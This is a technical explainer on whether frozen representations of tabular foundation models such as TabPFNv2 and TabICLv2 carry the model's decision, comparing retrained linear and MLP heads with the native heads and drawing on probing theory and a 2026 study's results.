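# Does a frozen representation carry the model's decision? What retrained linear and MLP heads can show

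## The question, the models and the method

Each layer of a neural network classifier turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another, and a small final component, the head, turns the last vector into one score per class. The vector at a given layer is the network's representation of its input at that layer. To find out what a representation contains, researchers often freeze the network, discard its head and train a new one on the same vectors. If the new head predicts as well as the original, the vectors must contain the necessary information in a form that a small classifier can use. If it predicts much worse, there are several possible explanations.

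*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes from one procedure. It tests models that predict missing labels in tables of data, using 49 classification datasets. With their own heads, TabPFNv2 has an average accuracy of 0.854 and TabICLv2 0.864. A new head with one hidden layer, trained on TabICLv2's frozen final representation, came within 0.8 percentage points (pp) of the model's own accuracy. The same kind of head on TabPFNv2 fell 24.9 pp short. Both gaps are averages over the 42 datasets on which both methods ran to completion. A classifier that always predicts the most common class scores about 0.50 on the full benchmark, so the new head lost most of TabPFNv2's advantage over this baseline.

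This is odd because TabPFNv2's own head is also a small network with one hidden layer and also works from the final representation. A small readout with an accuracy of about 0.85 therefore exists, but training the new head did not produce it.

### Frozen vectors and fresh heads

Let $h$ be the representation of one table row, a vector with $d$ entries, and let $C$ be the number of classes. The native head is the function that turns $h$ into class scores, which the model's developers trained together with all the other layers. A fresh head starts with untrained weights, and its training changes only those weights, not the layers that produce $h$. The term "readout" covers both heads, as well as rules without trained weights, such as copying the label of the most similar row.

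The simplest fresh head is linear:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_c z_c$$

Each class has one row of weights in $W$, and its score $z_c$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ plus a constant. The middle formula turns the scores into probabilities. The boundary between any two classes is flat, so a linear head does well only if flat boundaries roughly separate the classes. Biloš and colleagues fit their linear head by logistic regression, which picks weights that make the known labels probable while penalizing large weights.

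A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer puts a non-linear step in between:

$$z = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $\phi$ is the GELU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Because $\phi$ is nonlinear, the boundaries between classes can bend. An MLP with a few hidden units can therefore separate some classes that no linear head can, such as two classes distinguished by whether two entries of $h$ have the same sign or opposite signs.

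Researchers call the linear version a linear probe when they use it to test what a layer contains, which was its earlier use. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks, without affecting the networks' own training, and found that the classes became easier to separate linearly with depth. Later work on language models adapted the idea. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) traces one line of that work to the "logit lens", a method published in 2020 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It trains nothing and applies a model's own output layer to vectors from earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that this method can be brittle, and added a small learned correction for each layer, which they called the "tuned lens".

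### Predicting from a labelled table

TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 are tabular foundation models, which take a whole dataset as input. The dataset is split into context rows, which have labels, and query rows, which don't. In a single pass, the model predicts the query labels without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, has weights fitted to one dataset. The dataset credit-g, for example, has 1,000 rows, 20 features and two classes. With the 80/20 split that Biloš and colleagues use, the model receives 800 labelled rows and predicts the labels of the other 200.

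The ability comes from pretraining on a very large number of artificial tables. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, train the model to make an average loss over such tables small. The loss amounts to

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\,\log q_\theta(y^{*} \mid x^{*}, D_c)$$

Training shows the model the labelled context rows $D_c$ of a synthetic dataset $D$ and the features $x^{*}$ of a held-out row, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the probability $q_\theta$ that the model gives to the row's true label $y^{*}$. By their developers' count, TabPFNv2 was trained on about 130 million such datasets and TabICLv2 on about 35 million.

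Pretraining fits the native head once, over millions of tables, and its weights stay the same for every new table. Biloš and colleagues fit a fresh head for each dataset on its context rows, 800 of them for credit-g, and score it on the query rows. Unlike the native head, the fresh head can adapt to each table, but it has to learn everything from the context rows.

### Three architectures

The study also covers a third model, Mitra. All three models are transformers, which represent their input as a set of tokens, each with its own vector, and update these vectors block by block. In each block, an attention step gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights computed from the vectors. An MLP then processes each token separately.

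| Model | Native accuracy | Parameters | Main stack | Native head (widths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 7.24 million | 12 blocks, width 192 | 192 → 768 → 10 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 27.55 million | 12 blocks, width 512 | 512 → 1,024 → 10 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 75.67 million | 12 blocks, width 512 | 512 → 10 |

TabPFNv2 keeps a token for every cell of the table, or more exactly for every small group of features in a row. Its blocks alternate between attention across the rows within a column and attention across the columns within a row. The labels have their own column, so a row with $d$ features becomes $d+1$ tokens (Ye, Liu and Chao, 2025, *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*). A query row has no label, so the model fills its label token with a dummy value, such as the average of the context labels, and the attention steps then bring in information from the rest of the table.

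Biloš and colleagues instead summarize TabPFNv2 as mixing the labels into the feature tokens. Qu and colleagues agree with Ye's group that TabPFNv2 appends the target as an additional column, so the label-column description has better support. The difference matters because a vector from a label cell may hold different information from a vector from a feature cell, and a new head can use only the vectors it gets.

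TabICLv2 compresses each row into a single vector before its main 12-block stack compares rows. One transformer processes each column of the table. A second works within each row and condenses the features into four summary vectors of width 128, which the model joins end to end into one vector of width 512. In the main stack, query rows attend only to context rows. The model adds a learned embedding of each context row's class label to all of the row's feature tokens at the start, and introduces the label again when the row vectors enter the main stack. Because of the first step, a context row's vector already contains label information before it reaches the main stack. Biloš and colleagues mention only the second step in their outline of the architecture, although they discuss the first elsewhere.

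Mitra has a per-cell layout like TabPFNv2's, with a separate label slot in each row. It embeds every column the same way and uses no positional encoding (no marker of a column's or row's position), so the order of the columns doesn't affect its predictions.

In all three models, a row's own label is an input to its vectors only if the row is a context row. A head trained on context rows and applied to query rows therefore receives somewhat different vectors than those it was trained on.

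### The native heads and the tokens they take

TabPFNv2's native head is an MLP that takes the final vector of the query row's dummy-label token and returns ten scores, one for each class the model can handle. Ye and colleagues describe it this way, and so does *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), an interpretability study of the same model. The head does not receive the vectors of the query's feature cells, which can influence the prediction only through what attention has already moved into the label token.

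The head's hidden layer is 768 units wide, based on the parameter counts that Rezaei Balef and colleagues list, which are 148,224 for the first layer and 7,690 for the second. A layer from 192 inputs to 768 hidden units has 192 × 768 weights and 768 biases, or 148,224 parameters. A layer from 768 units to ten outputs has 768 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 7,690. This width is consistent with the code documentation of *PerFeatureTransformer*, the class that implements TabPFN, which gives the default hidden width of its MLPs as four times the width of the token vectors.

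Qu and colleagues report that TabICLv2 uses a two-layer MLP with 1,024 hidden units and ten outputs. The MLP's input is the query row's vector after the last block. Each row has only one vector at that stage, so the choice of vector is unambiguous.

These widths conflict with those reported for the central experiment. Biloš and colleagues say that they matched the hidden layer of each fresh MLP to that of the original decoder, and give 192 units for TabPFNv2 and 512 for TabICLv2. The original decoders' hidden layers are actually four times and twice as wide, respectively. Both reported figures equal the width of the head's input vector, which suggests that they mistook the input width for the hidden width. This probably explains little of the 24.9 pp, since a linear head with no hidden layer did about as well as the MLP on TabICLv2, but the fresh MLP on TabPFNv2 was still smaller than the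 decoder it replaced.

Mitra's native head maps 512 inputs directly to ten outputs, so it is linear. Biloš and colleagues give its shape but not which token it takes as input. The query's label slot is the natural candidate, by analogy with TabPFNv2.

The native heads of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 have fixed weights, so they cannot adapt to the dataset. Their only input is one vector from the query row, and they have no access to the context rows. The model must therefore finish comparing the query with the labelled examples before the head is applied, and it must encode the result the same way for every table. A pattern that means "class 3" on credit data must also mean "class 3" on medical data. In that sense, the final label token of TabPFNv2 carries the model's decision by construction, and any explanation of the fresh head's failure must be compatible with this.

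The newest TabPFN model no longer has this kind of head for multiclass classification. Its technical report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), describes a decoder that averages the labels of the context rows, weighted by attention. Versions up to TabPFN-2.6 used an MLP.

### Three questions that sound alike

The statement that a successful fresh head shows "what the model knows" combines several claims that need different evidence.

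To test whether the true label can be read from the representation, one trains a readout on true labels and scores it on the true labels of other rows. The gap to native, the measure used for this question, is the model's accuracy with its own head minus the readout's accuracy. The answer depends on which readouts one allows, and the theory of usable information makes that dependence explicit.

A fresh head could in principle match the native accuracy exactly and still be a poor guide to what the model decides in a given case. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 86% of the rows in a two-class table. If their errors never fall on the same row, they disagree on 28% of the rows. The test here therefore measures row-by-row agreement between the readout's answers and the model's answers, including mistakes.

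A probe can find label information in a vector even when the native head ignores it. Showing that the model uses this information requires changing something inside the network and observing how the prediction responds. Biloš and colleagues did this with knockouts, which disable single components. With part of TabPFNv2's first block disabled, a newly trained probe still recovered labels at a later layer better than chance, while a probe fitted to the intact network lost 37.6 percentage points. Some class information had survived, but in a form that no longer suited a readout built for the intact model.

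*When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of TabPFN-3, draws a similar distinction between "predictive decodability", the information about the label that one can extract from a layer, and "native-decoder alignment", how well the layer's vectors suit the model's own decoder. The two can differ widely. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer of six tabular models and got good predictions from early layers, where the original decoder did poorly even though the vectors contained the answer. At the final layer of TabPFNv2, the original decoder succeeds where the retrained heads fail.

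## Theory: what a readout's success or failure implies

### A head that already works

Let $g$ be a model's native head and $h$ the query row's final vector. If the model computes its class scores from $h$ alone, as $g(h)$, then $h$ determines the prediction, and rows with identical vectors get identical predictions. If a newly trained head does badly on the same vectors, that shows only that one training procedure missed a good readout.

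The same reasoning applies to true labels. Since $g$ is itself a readout of $h$, at least one readout is as accurate as $g$. A linear head, or an MLP narrower than $g$, is not guaranteed to be that accurate, because it may be unable to compute the same function as $g$.

All of this assumes that the fresh head takes the same vectors as the native head, for the same rows. This is easy to get wrong in TabPFNv2, whose native head takes only one of a query row's many final vectors. Biloš and colleagues locate TabPFNv2's prediction at "the query cell" without specifying which cell. Their count of its tokens includes feature cells but no label column, although their count for Mitra includes a label slot in each row. It is therefore unclear which vectors their code extracted from TabPFNv2, the model on which the fresh heads failed, so the assumption is unconfirmed there.

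Ensembling can break the condition too. Released tabular models often average their predictions over several copies of a table with the columns in different orders, so the vector from a single pass doesn't determine the final prediction. In TabPFN-3 the condition fails by design, because the decoder uses the context rows as well as the query vector. A head that receives only the query vector could fail there because it lacks the information the decoder gets from those rows.

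The existence argument leads to a positive control, meaning a test whose correct outcome is known in advance. A fresh head with exactly the native head's shape and a copy of its weights must reproduce the native accuracy when scored before any training. If it doesn't, the vectors, rows or preprocessing differ from those of the native head, and the comparison is invalid.

The next step is to train this copy on the context rows with the fresh head's settings. If its accuracy on query rows falls, even at a small learning rate, the training leads away from a good solution, and a better search from a random start would not have helped. If the accuracy holds, a good head is compatible with the training rows, but training from random weights leads to a worse one.

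Biloš and colleagues control for the opposite error by training the same probe on a copy of the model with random transformer weights. This control shows how much of a probe's success does not come from pretraining, but it cannot explain why a probe fails.

### Usable information

The claim that $h$ determines the prediction is weak, because the raw table determines it too. Since every layer of the network is a fixed function of its input, the table and the weights are enough to determine the prediction. Standard information theory cannot express what the layers add, because under its data-processing inequality no function of $X$ can carry more information about $Y$ than $X$ does.

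BERT is a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded that if different sentences always get different vectors, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. Probing the vectors for more grammatical information than the sentences contain would then be pointless.

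Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, avoid this by fixing in advance which readouts count. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of readouts, such as all linear heads, and let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that readout $f$ gives to label $y$ after receiving $x$. They define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

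$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

The first line is the lowest average log loss that the family can reach or approach. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the readout receives no input, so its best prediction is the class frequencies. Usable information is the reduction in loss that the input allows, measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family to be able to ignore its input. A head can do this by setting its weights to zero.

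If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, encrypted messages contain everything about the sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the messages.

The smallest example is XOR. Take two independent fair bits $a$ and $b$, and let $Y$ be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Without the bits, the uncertainty about $Y$ is 1 bit. A linear head computes $z=w_1a+w_2b+c$ and converts it into a probability that $Y=1$. Its loss on an input is $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is $z$ if $Y=1$ and $-z$ if $Y=0$. Over the four equally likely inputs, the margins add up to

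$$-c+(w_1+c)+(w_2+c)-(w_1+w_2+c)=0$$

The loss is a convex function of $m$, so its average is at least its value at the average margin, which is $\log_2 2=1$ bit. Setting all the weights to zero gives exactly this loss, so the usable information for linear heads is $1-1=0$ bits.

One hidden layer with two units is enough to change this. With $\text{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$, let

$$u=\text{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

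The value of $u$ is 0, 1 or 0 when $a+b$ is 0, 1 or 2, so $u$ equals $Y$. The score $z=k(2u-1)$ has a loss of $\log_2(1+e^{-k})$ on every input, which approaches zero as $k$ grows, so the usable information is 1 bit. GELU units with large weights can approximate ReLU as closely as needed, so the MLPs in the central experiment could do the same. If a later layer of a network stored $u$ as a separate entry in the vector, the usable information for linear heads would rise from 0 to 1 bit, while the Shannon information would stay at 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can combine high total information with low usable information.

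A readout can reach 75% accuracy from a vector with no usable information for its family, because the linear rule "predict 1 unless both bits are 0" is right on three of the four inputs. One therefore cannot convert the gap between a readout's accuracy and native accuracy into bits of usable information.

A fitted head only ever gives a lower bound on usable information. Let $L(f)$ be the expected log loss of a head $f$ on new rows. For any head $f$ in $\mathcal V$, and any family that can reproduce the class frequencies,

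$$H(Y)-L(f)\;\le\; I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y)\;\le\; I(h;Y)$$

A successful head raises the left side, which proves that the information is usable. A failed head leaves the left side low, which is compatible with any value of the middle term. If $\mathcal V$ contains the native head $g$, we can substitute $g$ for $f$, so the usable information is at least what the model itself extracts, even if a newly trained head from the same family does badly.

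### Four sources of a gap

A fresh head can fall short because its family is too weak, because it had too few training rows, because the optimiser stopped at a poor solution, or because the training rows differ from the test rows. One can separate these causes exactly by comparing the fitted head $\hat f$ with some ideal heads from the same family. Let $f_{\text{query}}$ be the best head for query rows, $f_{\text{context}}$ the best head for an unlimited supply of context rows, and $f_n$ the head with the lowest loss on the $n$ context rows at hand. With $L$ as the expected log loss on query rows,

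$$\begin{aligned}L(\hat f)-L(g)=\;&[L(f_{\text{query}})-L(g)] &&\text{(family)}\\+\;&[L(f_{\text{context}})-L(f_{\text{query}})] &&\text{(row difference)}\\+\;&[L(f_n)-L(f_{\text{context}})] &&\text{(sample size)}\\+\;&[L(\hat f)-L(f_n)] &&\text{(optimisation)}\end{aligned}$$

The family term can be negative, because a fresh head, unlike the native head, can adapt to one table, but it cannot be positive if the family contains $g$. That guarantee does not apply to the fresh MLP on TabPFNv2, which was narrower than the native head according to the reported widths. It would apply to a fresh head with 768 hidden units.

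The sample-size term is a worry for any head fitted to one table. On credit-g, a two-class table, the fresh MLP for TabPFNv2 has 37,442 weights and biases and 800 training rows. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far an estimate of usable information from $n$ rows can be from the truth. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\big|I_{\mathcal V}-\hat I_{\mathcal V}\big|\le 4\,\mathfrak R_n+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

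$\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well the family can fit random noise on $n$ rows, and $B$ limits the size of the log probabilities. For heads whose probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, $B$ is about 4.6. With 800 rows and $\delta=0.05$, the second term alone is about 0.80 nats, which is more than the entropy of a two-class label (at most 0.69 nats). The bound therefore does not guarantee that 800 rows are enough, although actual errors are probably much smaller because it covers the worst case.

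Optimisation matters less for the linear head than for the MLP. Logistic regression has no poor local minima, and Biloš and colleagues allow its solver up to 2,000 steps in their standard protocol. Training an MLP is not guaranteed to reach the best solution, and different random starts can lead to different solutions. However, the standard protocol also penalises large weights. If the classes differ along a direction in which the vectors hardly vary, a good linear head needs large weights, so the penalty effectively excludes it.

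The row difference is the least familiar cause, and it can make a head fail completely on its own. Suppose one entry of each context row's vector copies the row's own label, and another entry holds a prediction from the other rows that is right 86% of the time. A head trained on context rows will rely on the copy, because it is always right. In query rows, a dummy value replaces the label, so the copy is constant and the head gives nearly the same answer for every query row. Its accuracy drops to about that of guessing the most common class, although the 86% prediction is still in the vector. More context rows would make this worse, because the copy is right in all of them.

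Scoring the same head on held-out context rows would hide the problem, because their vectors also contain the copy. Biloš and colleagues score linear probes on held-out context rows "unless stated otherwise", but they use query rows to compare fresh heads.

The training loss helps identify why a readout fails. If the loss stays high, the cause is the family or the optimiser. If it is near zero but query accuracy is still poor, the cause is more likely too few rows or the wrong kind of row. The terms can also offset each other. For example, stopping training early leaves the optimiser short of $f_n$ but can still improve results on new rows.

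### How large should a probe be?

Research on language models has argued about the choice of $\mathcal V$ since 2019, mostly out of concern that probes succeed too easily. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on reads these categories from the vectors or learns them itself from its training data. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag out of 45 and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. Pretraining cannot have prepared the vectors for these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, they found:

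| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one, so its high accuracy is poor evidence that the layer represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6) than on its first, but its selectivity is higher there, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may only make words easier to identify.

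The same concern applies to tables. A head trained on 800 labelled rows is an ordinary classifier, and if $h$ retains enough of the raw features, the head can learn to predict the labels from them without relying on in-context learning. A head's success on TabICLv2 therefore needs a baseline, such as the same head trained on the raw features.

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity rewards probes for memorising badly, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. The best possible solution to the control task is a lookup table, and they see no reason to prefer probes that cannot build one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper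 therefore questions the premise that a representation cannot encode random labels.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy, and newer studies design them to test for specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes might succeed by detecting where in a chain of reasoning a vector came from. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control. For tabular heads, a control should test whether the head succeeds by using the row's own label.

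Pimentel and colleagues' own recommendation is to use the best-performing probe, however large. For a probe $q$ that predicts a tag $T$ from a vector $R$,

$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T\mid R)+\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid R)\big)$$

The left side is the probe's log loss. The KL term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss is therefore never less than the remaining uncertainty, and a better probe brings it closer to that value. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a probe "reads" the structure or "learns the task". *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) adopts the same criterion.

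The argument is sound if the question is how much information a vector contains, but the data-processing inequality already answers that question. Pimentel and colleagues concede that a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. They call for a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract, which they say does not yet exist, with the possible exception of Xu and colleagues' theory.

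Their experiments include a close parallel to the failed head on TabPFNv2. They compared BERT's vectors with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. If BERT's vectors are all distinct, as they assume, each one determines the word and hence its fastText vector, so it contains at least as much information about the tag. Yet for Turkish, with more than 37,000 training words, the best of 50 MLP probes on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag, while the best on fastText left 0.23. BERT also did worse in several other languages. Under their assumption, the probes must have missed information in BERT's vectors, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to the finite training set.

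*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that Hewitt and Liang's method of randomising the labels is equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' method of degrading the representation, as long as the control is random.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count effort along with accuracy. Imagine a sender who has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, where a label with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end:

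$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, and $S$ is the number of blocks. The code is short when the probe learns from few examples. In a second version, the variational code, the code length explicitly includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights.

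Codelength improves on accuracy most clearly at ELMo's layer 0, which ignores context. An MLP with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on random tags and 93.7% on real grammatical ones, so judged by accuracy, the layer represents the random tags better. The variational code was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. Codelength ranked the two tasks correctly in all 10 probe settings, while accuracy ranked them wrongly in 8.

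Codelength still depends on the probe used for compression. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, point out that the best readout changes with the number of training examples, so any fixed choice penalises some representations. They let the code switch between several readouts as the number of examples grows. Their proof that switching adds little to the codelength assumes a simpler class of models than neural networks and training that finds the maximum-likelihood weights. They acknowledge that stochastic gradient descent does not find these weights.

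For a failed head on a tabular model, codelength is the most useful of these measures because it distinguishes a representation from which a head needs many rows to learn from one that requires few. But none of these measures detects a difference between training and test rows. In the example with the copied label, context rows would yield a very short code and a probe would have very low log loss on them, yet the head would still fail on every table's query rows.

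### What a second architecture adds

A large gap on TabPFNv2 alone could come from an unsuitable learning rate or a bug in the training code. The small gap on TabICLv2 makes these explanations much less likely. If 800 rows were too few for any MLP head, or if the optimiser failed on every input, the head on TabICLv2 should have failed too. That head also had more parameters to fit. At the reported width, it has 263,682 weights and biases on a two-class table, about seven times as many as the head on TabPFNv2.

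This reasoning removes only causes that would affect both models about equally. TabICLv2's result shows that 800 rows were enough for that model. A few dozen might be enough if its classes form well-separated clusters, while TabPFNv2's classes might depend on a faint direction that 800 rows do not reveal. The weight penalty could be harmless at one model's scale and damaging at the other's. A row's own label enters the two networks by different routes, so context-row and query-row vectors may differ much more in one network than in the other. Picking the wrong token is a risk only in TabPFNv2.

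The two models differ in all these respects at once, so we can't tell from the asymmetry alone which difference is responsible. Biloš and colleagues conclude that TabICLv2 "admits a class-clustered linear readout family" and that TabPFNv2 does not. Only the first conclusion follows from the fresh heads, because the successful linear head on TabICLv2 is an example of such a readout, whereas the procedure may have missed a better linear head on TabPFNv2.

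Mitra allows a cleaner test of whether the new head is too weak, because its native head is also linear. A newly trained linear head fell 8.3 pp short of the native one. If both heads received the same vector, a lack of expressive power cannot explain the gap, though the weight penalty could. However, the comparison applied each readout at its "preferred layer", so the two heads may have had different inputs.

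Finding a cause that depends on the architecture requires changing the procedure as well as the model. For example, one could train both heads on out-of-fold embeddings, which are computed for each training row with its own label hidden, as if it were a query row. If TabPFNv2's gap then shrank and TabICLv2's did not change, the difference between training and query rows would explain that part of the asymmetry, even though the original procedure was identical for both models.

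## Retrained heads on TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2

Biloš and colleagues describe the fresh-head experiment in one paragraph of an appendix. For each dataset, they fitted a linear head and an MLP head (192 hidden units for TabPFNv2, 512 for TabICLv2) to the context rows and scored both on the query rows. They name L-BFGS and AdamW as the optimisers. They use L-BFGS for logistic regression elsewhere, so they presumably trained the MLP with AdamW, a form of gradient descent. They give no learning rate, number of training steps or stopping rule for the MLP.

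These are the averages over the 42 datasets on which both methods finished:

| Model | Fresh head | Accuracy | Gap to native (pp) | 95% interval for the gap | Datasets where the fresh head was worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Linear | 0.582 | 26.5 | 19.1 to 34.7 | 39 of 42 |
| TabPFNv2 | MLP | 0.598 | 24.9 | 18.0 to 32.5 | 38 of 42 |
| TabICLv2 | Linear | 0.849 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.2 | not reported |
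| TabICLv2 | MLP | 0.847 | 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.5 | not reported |

The hidden layer made little difference. On TabPFNv2 it closed 1.6 pp of the linear head's 26.5 pp gap, or about 6%. On TabICLv2 the MLP did very slightly worse than the linear head. The difference between the two models' gaps fell from 25.8 pp with linear heads to 24.1 pp with MLPs. If TabPFNv2's classes had only needed curved boundaries, 192 hidden units would probably have helped more. However, the result does not rule out a good non-linear readout, such as the native head.

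Biloš and colleagues trained XGBoost, a widely used classifier based on decision trees, directly on the tables' columns, and it averaged 0.828 on the full benchmark of 49 datasets. On the same datasets, the linear head averaged 0.617 with TabPFNv2's vectors, much worse than XGBoost, and 0.859 with TabICLv2's, which is 3.1 pp better.

### How solid the gap is

To get the intervals, Biloš and colleagues averaged each dataset's results over random seeds and took the difference between the head's accuracy and the native accuracy. They then resampled these differences with replacement many times, averaged each sample, and kept the middle 95% of the averages. Each interval is roughly $2\times1.96\times s/\sqrt{42}$ wide, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference across the 42 datasets. The intervals for the MLP heads imply that $s$ is about 24 pp on TabPFNv2 and 2 pp on TabICLv2.

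TabPFNv2's gap therefore varies between datasets by about as much as its average. In a smaller experiment from the same study, with one seed per dataset, a linear head on TabPFNv2's final vectors scored 0.996 on banknote-authentication, leaving almost no room for improvement. On mfeat-factors, a ten-class table of handwritten digits, the head scored 0.670, while TabPFNv2 itself reaches 0.961. An explanation of why the head fails on some tables should also account for why it succeeds on others.

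The study also includes a sign test, which ignores the size of the gaps and counts only which head won. If the native head and the fresh MLP were equally likely to win on each dataset, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 38 to 4, in either direction, would be

$$p=\frac{2}{2^{42}}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{42}{k}=\frac{2\times 124{,}314}{4.398\times10^{12}}\approx 5.7\times10^{-8}$$

Biloš and colleagues report a two-sided p-value of about $3\times10^{-8}$, but that is the one-sided value, $2.8\times10^{-8}$, so they probably forgot to double it. The conclusion is the same with either value.

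The test also assumes that the datasets are independent, but six of them describe the same handwritten digits with different features. Counting those six as one dataset, and assuming that the fresh head lost on all of them, leaves 33 losses out of 37. The two-sided probability is then still only about $1.1\times10^{-6}$. Chance is not a plausible explanation for TabPFNv2's gap, but the test does not identify the cause.

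### Reconciling the 42 and 49 datasets

On the full benchmark, the linear head's gap is 23.7 pp for TabPFNv2 (0.617 against 0.854) and 0.5 pp for TabICLv2 (0.859 against 0.864). Both gaps are slightly larger on the 42 shared datasets. In their main text, Biloš and colleagues compare TabICLv2's 0.859 on the full benchmark with TabPFNv2's 0.582 on the shared datasets, which makes the contrast look slightly larger than it is on either set.

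If the results on the shared datasets are the same in both analyses, one can work out TabPFNv2's average gap on the other seven:

$$\frac{49\times23.7-42\times26.5}{7}\approx 6.9\ \text{pp}$$

The same calculation gives a native accuracy of about 0.90 and a linear-head accuracy of about 0.83, so the linear head does comparatively well on the seven missing datasets.

The seven missing datasets may be the ones that do not come from OpenML, a public repository of datasets, since exactly 42 of the 49 do. Those seven are three small classics (iris, wine and breast cancer) and four synthetic tables, one of which has random labels that no model can predict. Six easy tables and that one would have an average accuracy of about 0.90, which is consistent with this explanation. But this is a guess, because Biloš and colleagues describe the 42 only as the datasets where both methods completed.

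The linear score also changes from run to run. On the same 49 datasets, a separate analysis with ten seeds instead of five gives 0.602 for a linear probe on TabPFNv2's last layer, compared with 0.617 above. The 1.5 pp difference is almost as large as the MLP's 1.6 pp gain over the linear head, so that gain is uncertain.

### Accuracy by depth

The same kind of probe can show how the gap develops through the network if it is fitted at earlier layers. Biloš and colleagues fitted linear probes after every block of TabPFNv2 and Mitra. For TabICLv2 they report linear probes at only two points in the main stack, but they give the accuracy after every block of a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the majority label among the five context rows with the most similar vectors.

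The blocks of TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 are numbered from 0 and those of Mitra from 1, so the table gives both numbers. The Mitra column covers the first of that model's two released versions, on 45 datasets.

| Layer (TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 / Mitra) | TabPFNv2, linear | Mitra, linear | TabICLv2, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | 0.307 | 0.576 | 0.824 |
| 1 / 2 | 0.320 | 0.681 | 0.825 |
| 2 / 3 | 0.287 | 0.698 | 0.827 |
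| 3 / 4 | 0.446 | 0.713 | 0.829 |
| 4 / 5 | 0.522 | 0.731 | 0.835 |
| 5 / 6 | 0.445 | 0.752 | 0.832 |
| 6 / 7 | 0.460 | 0.759 | 0.837 |
| 7 / 8 | 0.470 | 0.771 | 0.837 |
| 8 / 9 | 0.467 | 0.777 | 0.847 |
| 9 / 10 | 0.780 | 0.718 | 0.849 |
| 10 / 11 | 0.798 | 0.753 | 0.855 |
| 11 / 12 | 0.602 | 0.676 | 0.856 |

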